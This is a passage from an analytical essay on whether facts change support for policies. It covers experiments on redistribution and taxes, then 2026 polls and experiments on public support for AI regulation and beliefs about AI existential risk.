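To test the effect of distrust, the researchers recruited another 899 people and asked some of them questions that reminded them of what they disliked about government, such as lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. This lowered the share who trusted the government from 12.5% to under 7%, without clearly changing how serious they thought poverty was. Support for aid to the poor, food stamps and public housing fell by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 4. Support for the minimum wage did not fall, which makes sense because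 employers pay it without the money going through the government.

This is good evidence that distrust lowers support for redistribution, but weaker evidence that it explains why the inequality facts had so little effect. Those facts had reduced trust by only half as much, so on the same scale the lost trust would have lowered support by perhaps 0.08, or roughly three percentage points on a yes-or-no question. A drop that size could have cancelled out a small gain in support but not a large one. A direct test would be to raise people's trust before giving them the facts, then measure whether the facts had more effect. Kuziemko and colleagues leave the effect of raising trust to future work.

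Another possibility is that people do not connect a problem with the policies meant to reduce it. In one experiment, respondents drew up a minimum monthly budget for a family like their own, and about three quarters set it above the income of a family at the poverty line. The exercise raised the share who called poverty a very serious problem by nine percentage points but hardly changed their policy views. Other respondents did a similar exercise and then saw what a full-time minimum wage job pays and that food stamps add $150 a month per person. They became more supportive of the minimum wage and food stamps, by about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 4, and somewhat more supportive of other aid, although they did not become more worried about poverty.

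So information about the policy raised support without raising concern, as it did in several climate experiments. But the two versions differed clearly only for the minimum wage. For food stamps and general aid, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Respondents who saw what the programmes do were also not consistently more willing to raise taxes on the rich to pay for them.

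### Which explanations of a tax change minds

*Understanding Tax Policy* (Stantcheva, 2021) provides the most direct comparison of different explanations. In early 2019, 2,784 Americans answered a survey about income tax and another 2,360 answered one about the estate tax. Both samples were close to representative. Some respondents watched one of three short videos in the style of an introductory economics class. One video explained who gains and who loses from a tax, another explained how taxes can harm the economy, for instance by discouraging work, and the third covered both topics.

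Stantcheva starts from a formula for the tax rate a person would want to set on top incomes. Without a term for the effect of top earners' pay on everybody else, it is

τ = (1 − g/γ) / (1 − g/γ + a × e)

where τ is the preferred rate and g is how much the person values an extra dollar for a top earner compared with a dollar for the average person. The share of revenue the government puts to good use is γ, e measures how much top incomes shrink when the tax rises, and a is a number that is lower when top incomes are more unequal. All of these are what the person believes, whether or not the beliefs are true.

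Suppose that for one person g is 0.5, a is 1.5 and e is 0.25 (all invented numbers). If the person thinks the government wastes nothing, γ is 1 and the preferred rate is 0.5/0.875, or 57%. If facts about inequality then lower g to 0.4, the preferred rate rises to 62%. If the person instead thinks the government wastes 60% of what it collects, γ is 0.4, and the person wants no tax on top earners before or after learning the facts. But someone who thinks the government wastes half would go from wanting no tax to wanting a rate of 35%. In this model, distrust always lowers the tax a person wants, but it does not always weaken the effect of alarming facts.

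In the surveys, support for progressive taxes was correlated more strongly with views on fairness, the benefits of redistribution and the government than with beliefs about economic harm. The videos produced a similar pattern. The video on winners and losers and the video that covered both topics increased support for more progressive taxes, but the video on economic harm had no effect.

This differs from the 20-country climate study, in which the belief that a policy would work predicted support best. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a redistributive tax is meant to move money from some people to others, so explaining who gains also explains whether it works. With a carbon tax, who gains is a separate question from whether the tax works.

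### When left and right draw different conclusions

The effect of facts about a problem can depend on whether people trust the proposed remedy. In *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution*, Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso (2018) surveyed people in France, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States about social mobility (how likely children from poor families are to move up). They gave a random part of the sample pessimistic information about mobility, which increased support for redistribution, mostly for policies meant to equalise opportunity.

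All of the increase came from left-wing respondents. The same information did not increase support for redistribution among right-wing respondents. Alesina and colleagues suggest this may be because they see the government as a "problem" rather than a "solution". A conservative who learns that poor children rarely move up may conclude that existing government programmes have failed and see no reason to pay for more. That isn't necessarily motivated reasoning, because the information doesn't cover whether the programmes work.

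Some respondents may also have learned little that was new. In an earlier summary, Alesina and colleagues (2017) wrote that Europeans already tend to be too pessimistic about mobility, while Americans are more optimistic. But novelty cannot explain the difference between left and right, because the left-wing respondents, whose policy views changed, were the more pessimistic group.

Stantcheva found that Democrats and Republicans differed at every step of their reasoning about taxes. They disagreed more about a tax's effect on the whole economy than about how individual taxpayers would respond to it. They also differed over values. About 85% of Democrats thought wealth was unfairly distributed, compared with 36% of Republicans. When respondents had to choose between letting wealthy parents pass on everything and giving children a more equal start, 58% sided with the parents. Learning how many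 estates pay the estate tax can correct a mistake about who pays, but it doesn't settle whether the parents' or the children's claim matters more.

The gap between the parties depended on how the money would be spent. Raising taxes to spend more on infrastructure had the support of 59% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans, compared with 76% and 43% for better schools for poor children. The Washington and Swiss evidence on earmarked carbon revenue also suggests that support for a tax depends on how the revenue is used.

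### Benefits that depend on other people

Voters may understand exactly what a policy will cost them and still misjudge it because they overlook how it will change other people's behaviour. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) argue in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* that this leads voters to choose bad policies. With a congestion charge, for example, drivers can easily see the fee but have to imagine the benefit, which is that other drivers stay at home.

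They tested the idea with a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers a player's own earnings but raises the other player's by more. The table shows what a player earns in a version with invented numbers. Under "Tax", players pay 1 if they cooperate and 6 if they don't. The last row shows a different reform, from a later experiment.

| | Both cooperate | Only I cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
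|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 6 | −4 | 10 | 0 |
| Tax | 5 | −5 | 4 | −6 |
| Priority rule | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Without the tax, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0. The tax makes cooperation the better choice, so both end up with 5. But a voter who expects the other player to keep not cooperating expects to get −5 under the tax instead of 0, and votes against it. In the experiment, most participants preferred the game without the tax, even though they would have earned more with it.

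Better information about other people's likely behaviour might correct this mistake. *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) changes the policy instead. Its "priority" rule takes money from a player who fails to cooperate when the other does, and rewards a player who cooperates alone. Some countries similarly move registered organ donors up the waiting list for transplants. In the table, a pessimist who expects to be the only one cooperating still gets 2, which is better than 0. Once everybody cooperates, nobody receives the reward or pays the penalty.

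In the laboratory experiment, 1,104 participants played five rounds without a policy and then voted on a reform. The tax received 27.5% of the vote. Adding a priority rule raised support to 41.7%, and the rule alone received 70%. The effects came mostly from participants with mistaken beliefs, and the people most pessimistic about others were the most likely to reject a reform.

The version with the priority rule also removed the tax and used larger rewards and penalties, so the rule alone did not produce the rise from 27.5% to 70%. Two anonymous players in a laboratory are also very different from an electorate with parties and advertisements, and voters must trust the government to pay the promised reward. But the rise was much larger than any change that explanations produced in the climate studies.

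It is uncertain how often this mistake matters outside the laboratory. Douenne and Fabre's French respondents mostly avoided it when judging how fuel prices affect driving, but they still rejected the tax. Experience may correct the mistake when people do make it. Ghidoni and colleagues' participants voted again after five rounds under the chosen policy, and support for both versions that included a tax had grown. Washington's voters also became more supportive of a carbon price after living with one.

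### When a fact changes a preference

These experiments and the climate studies together suggest that a fact is most likely to change someone's view of a policy if it is new to them, bears on who pays or whether the policy works, concerns a specific measure, and comes from a source they trust. None of these conditions is a strict rule.

**The fact is new.** The estate tax text worked on people who had been guessing. But Kuziemko and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Americans had very wrong beliefs about who receives welfare and how much it costs, and correcting those beliefs did not change their preferences. Kuziemko and colleagues suggest that racial stereotypes may explain the result. More generally, correcting a mistaken belief will not change someone's opinion if the belief was not the reason for it. New information is not always necessary either. Most Americans knew the level of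 the minimum wage, yet seeing what it means for a family's budget increased support for it.

**The fact bears on who pays or whether the policy works.** The estate tax text, Stantcheva's video on winners and losers, and the carbon tax video in the 20-country study all gave facts of this kind. The mobility facts concerned only the problem, but they still changed policy views on the left. Those respondents probably already believed that government programmes help, so they needed only a reason to want more of them. Stantcheva's video on economic harm is the opposite exception, since it described a drawback of the tax but did not reduce support. People may care more about fairness than economic harm, or they may not have believed that the harm would be large.

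**The fact concerns a specific measure.** Learning how few people pay the estate tax did not consistently change views on income tax or aid to the poor. This condition has the mildest exceptions. The slides on food stamps and the minimum wage also increased support for public housing, which they did not cover, so the effect spread to similar measures, as it did with the carbon tax video.

The evidence about trust in the source is mostly indirect. Kuziemko and colleagues reduced trust in the government, which would carry out the policy, rather than trust in the researchers who supplied the facts. A voter could believe an economist's account of a rebate but doubt that the government will ever pay it. The French survey could not separate these two kinds of trust.

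The estate tax does not fit this condition well, because support for it rose sharply in a sample where fewer than one in six people trusted the government. Kuziemko and colleagues suggest that people who want the tax to prevent dynasties might support it even if the government burned the money. If so, trust matters more for policies that promise people something in return, such as a carbon tax with dividend, than for those that only take from the very rich. But the Swiss inheritance tax was aimed at the very rich, and voters still rejected it by a wide margin.

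### What information experiments leave out

Effects fade, often within weeks. A month after the estate tax experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues invited 1,039 of the participants to answer again. Among the 145 who did, the effect had fallen from 34 points to 20, about 58% of its original size. Kuziemko and colleagues call the effect "virtually unchanged" in their introduction, which overstates how well it lasted. With so few respondents, the true effect after a month could have been anywhere from about 2 to 37 points.

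By the standards of this research, though, 58% after a month is good. The recession forecast that Haaland and colleagues describe lost more than half its effect in two weeks. Kuziemko and colleagues cite some less encouraging results:

- A message about economic aid to Bulgaria and Romania still affected Dutch respondents after one week but not clearly after two.
- The effect of an intensive exercise on campaign finance disappeared within ten days.
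- Television campaign advertisements persuaded people in the week they aired and had little effect afterwards.
- British participants spent a weekend with experts on crime and prisons, and even the immediate effects of that did not last ten months.

The fading of a message's effect matters less when people vote soon after hearing it, as in the Washington advertising experiment, than when a law has to survive several elections.

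Respondents' wish to please the researchers is harder to measure. Haaland and colleagues recommend a follow-up survey that looks unrelated to the original, but the month-later survey on the estate tax asked mostly the same questions, so participants could have recognised it. As an indirect check, Kuziemko and colleagues compared women with men, because earlier research suggests that women are more likely to give the desired answer. The effects were about the same for both. The small change in preferred income tax rates is more convincing evidence against this bias. The presentation clearly favoured higher taxes on the rich, so respondents who wanted to please the researchers would have raised their preferred rate by more than one point.

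Most of these experiments also leave out the other side's arguments. Stantcheva's two-sided video is an exception, and encouragingly, people still favoured more progressive taxes after hearing about the economic costs. But a campaign against a tax is much harsher than an economist calmly explaining both sides. Opponents choose the argument most likely to defeat the tax, repeat it for months and attack the people making the case for it. The estimated effect of the campaigns in Washington State was twice the gain from the climate policy video in high-income countries, though the estimate for the campaigns is uncertain.

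Finally, people in a survey have a reason to concentrate. Kuziemko and colleagues paid respondents $1.50 for about 15 minutes and showed them a pop-up window whenever they skipped a question. But 20% of those assigned to the information still quit before the end, compared with 9% of the control group. If people quit because they disliked what they were reading, the experiment would overstate the information's effect. However, those who quit had similar politics to those who stayed, and the main results remained when the researchers assumed that everyone who quit had typical conservative views. Stantcheva's respondents stayed for a median of 35 minutes. Few voters will spend that long on a tax they do not yet care about, and a campaign cannot pay them to do so.

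## What polls show about support for AI rules when a cost is named

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans were worried about AI and wanted more regulation of it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys with random samples. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, although the size of the gap depended on which answers people could choose. Pew Research Center includes a middle answer. In June 2026, 52% of its respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. In an Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

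In Pew's surveys, the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. It was still 52% in June 2026. The worried group was no larger after three years of warnings and rapidly improving AI, though the question doesn't measure whether people already in it became more worried.

Quinnipiac University Poll conducted the interviews for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in late September, soon after warnings about AI agents acting on their own. It found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can honestly be somewhat concerned, so the 38% who were very concerned are a better guide to alarm. Humans using AI to harm humanity were the greater concern for 52% of respondents,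 and autonomous AI agents were for 33%.

### How much regulation people want

In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, 43% of the people in that survey who expected AI to be very good for the country still wanted more regulation.

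In late September, AP-NORC, a joint centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half did about promoting innovation. Respondents could call every goal important, so these answers do not show which one they would give up.

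Many people who want AI rules distrust the government that would write them or the companies that would have to follow them. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Voters can distrust the government and still want it to act, though their distrust may matter more once a rule has a cost.

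The gap between the parties varies by question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. But the gap was only seven points on Pew's question about concern and excitement, and it is even smaller on some questions about rules.

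### Slower development as the price

Pollsters have often asked about AI rules that come with a stated cost, usually slower progress, and large majorities have supported them. In a Quinnipiac University poll run with the university's computing and business schools, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports a March 2025 poll for which the firm names no outside client. In it, 62% of voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", and 20% preferred fewer rules. On a similar question in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*.

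These questions present slower development as a drawback, but most respondents already want it. For the 64% who think AI is moving too fast, the clause beginning "even if" describes a benefit and gives them another reason to say yes.

Still, 86% is more than 64%, and the two polls took place in the same week, so at least a fifth of adults probably supported the standards without thinking that AI was moving too fast. For some of them, the slowdown may have been a real concession.

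The wording also favours rules in another way. Change Research asked respondents to choose between rules that make AI safe and fair and an option that might increase risk. No option let them say that strict rules would slow innovation without making anyone safer, which is the objection that hurt carbon taxes most.

### Falling behind China

Many people would mind if the US position against China weakened. In Change Research's 2025 poll, 65% of respondents, and 80% of Republicans, thought it worthwhile to try to keep the American lead in AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents considered it important to stay ahead of China. The same article reports that 81% put safety before innovation, but notes that it is unclear how people would rank safety against competition with China.

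Other pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and staying ahead of other countries. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research posed the trade-off more directly in an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans favored the rules than opposed them.

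This is the best evidence in these polls that people still support AI rules when the rules could mean losing something they care about. It also suggests that mentioning China is not enough to turn the public against regulation. But the loss would fall on the country as a whole and might never happen. Respondents did not have to imagine losing their own job or a service they use, and they were not hearing politicians say every day that the rules were letting China get ahead.

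### Choosing between invented regulations

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested the choice between safety and innovation more carefully. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States through a commercial online panel provider. They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random.

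The invented regulations varied in three features: purpose (making people safer from AI harms or strengthening technological innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms), and scope (national or international). Respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, then chose between two regulations in each of three pairs. They then did the same for policing and for warfare. The researchers combined the features at random, which let them isolate each feature's effect on respondents' choices.

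Safety mattered most to people, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

The 12 points need some unpacking. They mean that respondents chose safety regulations about 56% of the time and innovation regulations about 44%. But in roughly 43% of pairs both regulations had the same purpose, so the purpose could not affect the choice, and each regulation won half the time on average. If *s* is the share choosing safety in the other 57% of pairs, then

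0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *s* = 0.56

which gives an *s* of about 0.6. When people really had to choose between safety and innovation, then, safety won by roughly 60% to 40%. That is a clear majority, but well short of the 81% in the American poll.

Some of the difference comes from the method. Respondents who click at random pull the result towards 50%, and others may have cared more about who would write the rules. The sample also included China and India, where the preference for safety was weakest, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States.

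People who saw AI as a risk, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made no difference to which regulations people chose or whether they thought AI needed regulating. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and combined all seven countries, so a modest gap between American parties could exist but not show up in the combined results.

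The article concludes that rules which emphasise safety are "more likely to prove politically sustainable", which goes further than the experiment supports. Even the less popular features, such as rules meant to promote innovation, received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so a respondent who "supports regulation" may have a very permissive kind in mind. None of the regulations had a stated price either, and "innovation" is an abstract thing to give up.

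An earlier conjoint experiment in Germany, Britain, India, Chile and China included economic consequences. It started from dilemmas such as one where a workplace AI system leads to more hiring but passes on workers' data without their consent, while another asks for consent but replaces workers. Both the economic and the ethical features strongly affected whether people wanted to restrict or prohibit a system, and their relative weight varied by country. However, the experiment presented job gains and losses as effects of the AI system, not of a safety law.

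### Why support for a ban ranges from 21% to 82%

Support for halting advanced AI depends heavily on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and mostly asked them to choose between two policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause, asked about stopping development until companies had shown it to be safe. In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and Common Dreams reported the results.

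| What respondents considered | Source | Share for the halt or ban |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute | 21% |
| Four options for the pace of AI, including a stop until its safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll | 30% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 63% |
| An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Future of Life Institute | just under two-thirds |
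| A pause until a new regulator sets rules, and a ban on superintelligence | Common Dreams | more than two-thirds |
| Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | AI Policy Institute | 82% |

These policies differ, and AI that is smarter than humans is a higher threshold than AI more powerful than today's. But when the same voters compared a temporary ban with other options in the same survey, 63% preferred it to no regulation and only 21% preferred it to mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute reasonably interprets the 63% as opposition to leaving AI unregulated. Many people who tell pollsters they support a pause would probably accept a weaker policy. Americans gave similar answers when they had a middle option. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted to slow AI down, and the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* was that Americans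 want to slow development without stopping it.

Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and the ban by 66% to 21%. Among Democrats, 82% preferred the standards to no regulation, as did 77% of Republicans. The standards also had the most attractive description. They would address extreme risks, including the use of AI to create biological weapons and AI escaping human control, while the no-regulation option left users responsible for anything illegal. The description gave respondents little reason to doubt that the standards would work and mentioned no cost.

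When the institute varied its wording, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% for national-security testing to the 78% cited above. A majority supported oversight under every wording, but its size depended on the question.

The institute interprets its data centre questions less carefully. It reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails, but those shares appear to come from a question that offered only regulated or unregulated data centres. When respondents could choose a ban, only 47% of all voters chose the regulated data centre and 38% wanted none.

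Another weakness is that respondents came from opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Roser left such polls out of the comparison of five surveys, and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed. Such careless agreement could inflate the 82% in the last row, but it would not explain why people choosing between two policies preferred standards so consistently.

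### A price the respondent would pay

None of the questions above states what a safety rule would cost respondents' own households or how it would harm their jobs or favourite services. The nearest figures are for the household cost of building AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

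The first $5 therefore reduced support by 14 points, and the next $45 by only 11. People seem to have objected more to paying anything than to the amount. If AI rules cost people even a little money, polls that don't mention the cost could overstate support considerably, as polls on carbon taxes did before the Washington votes.

For now, though, the costs people can see come from building AI. A limit on data centres might look like a way to save money. If so, people worried about AI would also have a financial reason to support the limit, which people worried about the climate rarely have for a carbon tax. They would not have that reason to support a rule that delays a medical AI service or withdraws a model people use at work.

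A question that tested a personal cost might read as follows, with invented figures:

> Congress is considering a law under which the most powerful AI systems must pass an independent safety test before release. An AI subscription that costs $20 a month would go up to $25, and new versions would arrive six months later. Supporters say the tests would catch dangerous flaws. Opponents say the tests would miss the worst flaws and help foreign competitors. Would you vote for or against this law?

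A pollster would randomly vary the increase in the price of an AI subscription, telling one group there would be no increase, another that it would be $5 and another that it would be $20. Other groups could be told that their employer would have to stop using an AI system that does part of their work, or that a health service they rely on would close for a year. The survey should first ask respondents whether they pay for AI, because a higher subscription price would cost nothing to people who use a free version or don't use AI.

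The pollster would need nearly 1,600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions. About 200 per version would be enough to detect a drop as large as the one for the $5 energy bill. A single ordinary poll could therefore show whether support for AI rules is as sensitive to a household price as support for data centres is.

### Where AI ranks among other issues

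These surveys measure opinion about AI alone, so they don't show where it ranks against prices, health care or immigration. Someone can be very concerned about AI and still vote entirely on the cost of food. Similarly, the Yellow Vests worried about the climate but more often put purchasing power first.

The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. These are predictions about the country and only weak evidence of what would decide the respondents' own votes. A better measure would be to ask people to name the most important issue facing them, without suggesting AI, and count how many mention it.

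AI seems to have become important to some voters by the autumn of 2026. Claims Journal describes it as a key issue in the midterm elections because of data centres and the fear of job losses. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% said they would oppose a data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. In the Politico poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

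The worries that seem to be drawing more public attention to AI are mostly about bills and jobs. A candidate can respond to them by opposing a data centre or promising retraining, without supporting tests for dangerous AI capabilities. Neither party had much of an advantage on the issue in the AP-NORC poll, where 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

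### Why worry and support go together

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. It found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support slowing its development and to support outright bans. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support both, while people who trusted AI companies, or AI itself, were less likely to want restrictions.

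Lundgren and Tallberg also found more support for regulation among people who saw AI as a high risk, but no link with trust in the government. They asked whether AI "requires regulation", and agreeing with that commits a person to very little. The other study asked about a ban, which would give the government a good deal of power, so trust may matter more there.

The correlation between thinking AI is risky and supporting restrictions doesn't show that convincing more people of the risk would produce more support, because something else could cause both opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group of 100 people are wary of new technology in general and half are relaxed about it. Of the wary, 80% think AI is very risky and 80% want it slowed down. Of the relaxed, 20% think AI is very risky and 20% want it slowed down. Suppose also that within each half, people's view of the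 risk has no connection with their view of the policy. The two views would still be correlated across the whole group, because wary people are more likely to hold each of them.

Of the 50 people who then see a high risk, 40 are wary and 10 are relaxed, so 40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 34 want a slowdown. Of the 50 who see a low risk, 10 are wary and 40 are relaxed, so 10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2 = 16 want one. A poll would find 68% support among those who see a high risk and 32% among the rest. Yet a documentary that convinced every relaxed person that the risk is high, without making them warier of technology, would not increase support.

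Researchers can adjust for general wariness if they have measured it, but they can't adjust for everything. Support for a policy may also influence people's beliefs about risk. For example, an illustrator who wants image generators banned because they take away work has a motive to agree that AI also threatens humanity.

The party figures are another reason for caution. In the YouGov poll, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, they were only five points more likely to choose mandatory standards over no regulation. The polls were three months apart, and support near 80% in both parties left little room for a larger gap. Even so, most Republicans chose the standards without being nearly as alarmed as Democrats.

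Alarm may still raise support. Facts about climate change hardly changed the views of Douenne and Fabre's French respondents, but warnings about AI could have more effect because its dangers are newer to most people. Experiments can test whether they do.

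## Experiments that inform people about AI risk

In experiments, people who read warnings about AI usually come to see it as more dangerous. Some of these experiments also measured policy views, which changed much less. Researchers have rarely asked participants to accept a cost.

### Belief in the danger

The largest set of experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) surveyed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or, in the control group, nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style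 of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not style.

The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, as if about one respondent in four had moved up a point. On a scale from 1 to 10, also used in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, whereas a proportionally equal increase would have been about 0.56. After a correction for the number of tests, the 0.31 increase could easily be due to chance.

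Reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. In the third and larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Respondents also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

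*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding and regulatory attention. A survey respondent can rate every harm as serious, but newspapers, research funders and regulators have limited space, money and staff.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, about support for AI policies. The main text of their article focuses on distraction and doesn't report results for either. Their published findings are therefore about belief. Respondents rated what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter, but not how worried they felt.

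*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* also found that news items about extinction by AI raised American and Dutch participants' awareness of the risk. Support for government involvement in regulating AI was widespread among those with greater awareness, but this correlation doesn't show that awareness caused the support.

### An evening at Harvard and a survey of experts

A public lecture can give people far more information than five headlines. In March 2026, about 180 people came to an event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, one of the book's authors and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that superintelligent AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience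 asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

Respondents estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The abstract instead reports the median, which rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from broad ranges, so the median could only move in large jumps. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

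The survey had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may still have felt they should agree after an hour with the speaker. The audience was also unusual, as its average estimate on arrival was well above the 16% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. About 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The survey did not ask about any policy.

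Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about AI risk, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This fits the idea that warnings about AI most affect people who haven't heard them before. The evidence is thin, though, and Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when people who were surprised by it might have remembered knowing less than they did.

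Short readings did not clearly change the views of AI experts either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers. The 87 who got far enough in the survey each read one of four randomly assigned excerpts. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. No excerpt had a clear effect on how much the experts agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". But with only about 22 people per excerpt, the study could have detected only large effects.

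Field nevertheless suggests that experts may doubt the risk because they don't know the research on AI safety, rather than because they disagree with it. One term in the survey was *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the experts who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

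This is the information deficit model applied to experts, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its safety, and some of the sample researched AI safety for a living. The experiment gave other experts a chance to learn some of the arguments, and its results don't support the idea that learning them changes minds.

### From belief to regulation

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, measured both beliefs and policy views. They divided 2,142 Americans from an online survey platform into five groups. Two groups read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and that AI's total demand could rival that of whole countries. Two others read that AI could greatly reduce energy use and carbon emissions in American buildings. The fifth, a control group, read neither.

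All the answers in the table are on scales from −100 to 100, and the figures are changes relative to the control group.

| | Negative text | Positive text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | −29 | +21 |
| AI will be good for humanity | −11 | +2 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | +5 | −4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-controlled heating and cooling | −6 | +15 |
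| I will use AI chatbots more | −9 | −1 |
| I prefer a traditional thermostat to one with AI | −2 | −11 |

A single paragraph about electricity use therefore had a large effect on people's beliefs about AI and the environment. AI's use of electricity was probably newer to them than climate change was to Douenne and Fabre's French respondents, whose beliefs hardly changed.

But support for regulation rose by five points, less than a fifth of the change in belief. That is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, or about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Support had plenty of room to rise further, since the control group averaged about 42. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of the change and used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to call a result significant. On the usual two-sided test, the increase narrowly misses the conventional threshold for significance,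 and the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 11 points.

Brodeur and colleagues describe policy attitudes as "highly sensitive to framing", which is fair for attitudes to subsidies after the positive text but not for attitudes to regulation.

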